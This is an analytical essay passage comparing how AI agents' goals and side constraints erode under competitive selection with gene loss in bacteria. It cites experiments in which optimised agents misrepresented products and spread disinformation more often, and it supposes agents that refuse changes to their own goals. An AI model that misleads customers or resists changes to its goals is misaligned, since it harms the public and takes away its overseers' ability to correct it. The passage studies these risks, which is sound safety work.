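Agents with costly goals might also survive as a shrinking share of the population, which Bostrom distinguishes from dying out. If one lineage grows by 5% per generation and a rival that starts at the same size grows by 10%, then after 50 generations the slower one is 11 times its original size but makes up only 9% of the total. Bostrom questions whether the faster growers would leave the others' property alone. Even if they did, he would call the outcome a disaster, because most resources would go to agents that did nothing worthwhile with them.

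### Where genes and goals differ

Software has no built-in deletion bias like that of bacteria. A gene that a cell never uses gradually breaks, but a goal that an agent never acts on can last indefinitely if the agent checks its copies for errors. Language models that rewrite text can introduce a bias, though it may be toward either deleting text or adding it. In the experiments described earlier, one rewrite deleted nearly all of an agent's notes, while prompt optimisers usually made prompts longer.

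Developers can also put goals back. *Buchnera* has little chance of recovering a lost gene, but a developer can restore an old version of an agent or train a new one. Millidge notes that language models learn much about human values from human writing. Learning about a value isn't the same as having it, but it gives a developer who wants to instil that value in a new model a starting point.

A small supply of newly trained agents can keep a goal in the population even if the goal lowers reproduction. If it lowers reproduction by 10%, and new agents with the goal make up 5% of each generation, half the population eventually has it. At that point, training adds agents with the goal as fast as selection removes them. If these new agents made up more than 10% of each generation, agents without the goal would eventually disappear.

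Unlike bacteria, agents can look ahead. In the earlier example, selection removed a regulatory system that was only rarely useful. An agent that expected the rare event could store the relevant rule in a backup and reload it when needed. It could also refuse changes to itself that would alter its goals. But foresight can also speed up the loss. Bostrom points out that groups that expect more efficient rivals to overtake them may cut back on costly activities in advance.

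### Exceptions and side constraints

As bacterial genomes get smaller, regulatory genes usually disappear faster than other genes. The closest counterpart in an agent may be its exceptions and side constraints, such as "ask before spending more than $100" or "don't mislead customers". Like regulatory genes, they change behaviour in particular conditions and may bring little benefit the rest of the time. This comparison is an inference, and none of the experiments described earlier tested whether agents lose constraints faster than other parts of their goals.

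There are reasons to expect it, though. An agent can postpone making paperclips until it has won, but a constraint on how it competes applies from the start. Refusal rates also fell when researchers optimised agents only for performance. El and Zou's experiment partly fits, since nine of the ten problem rates in the comparison described earlier rose even though the instruction to stay faithful to the facts remained in place. The instruction had less influence, much as a gene can remain in the genome after a mutation has silenced it.

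Competition may not explain all of that change. In a simpler version of the training that used only the audience's choices, Qwen's rate of misrepresentation in sales pitches rose from 0.9% to 1.4%. But its pitches beat the untrained model's only 50.08% of the time. Llama's social media posts won 52.8% of the time, even though their rate of disinformation fell. If misleading customers gained Qwen almost nothing, the constraint against doing so may have weakened as a side effect of training.

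The comparison with bacteria also fails because an agent that has lost a constraint may do well while other people are harmed. A SAR11 cell with poor control of its cell cycle is itself harmed when conditions change, so selection should act against such cells wherever conditions change often. El and Zou note that the public typically bears the harm from deceptive marketing and disinformation, and that companies may face consequences only when a court finds them liable. If courts did so reliably, developers would have a reason to copy the agents that had kept their constraints.
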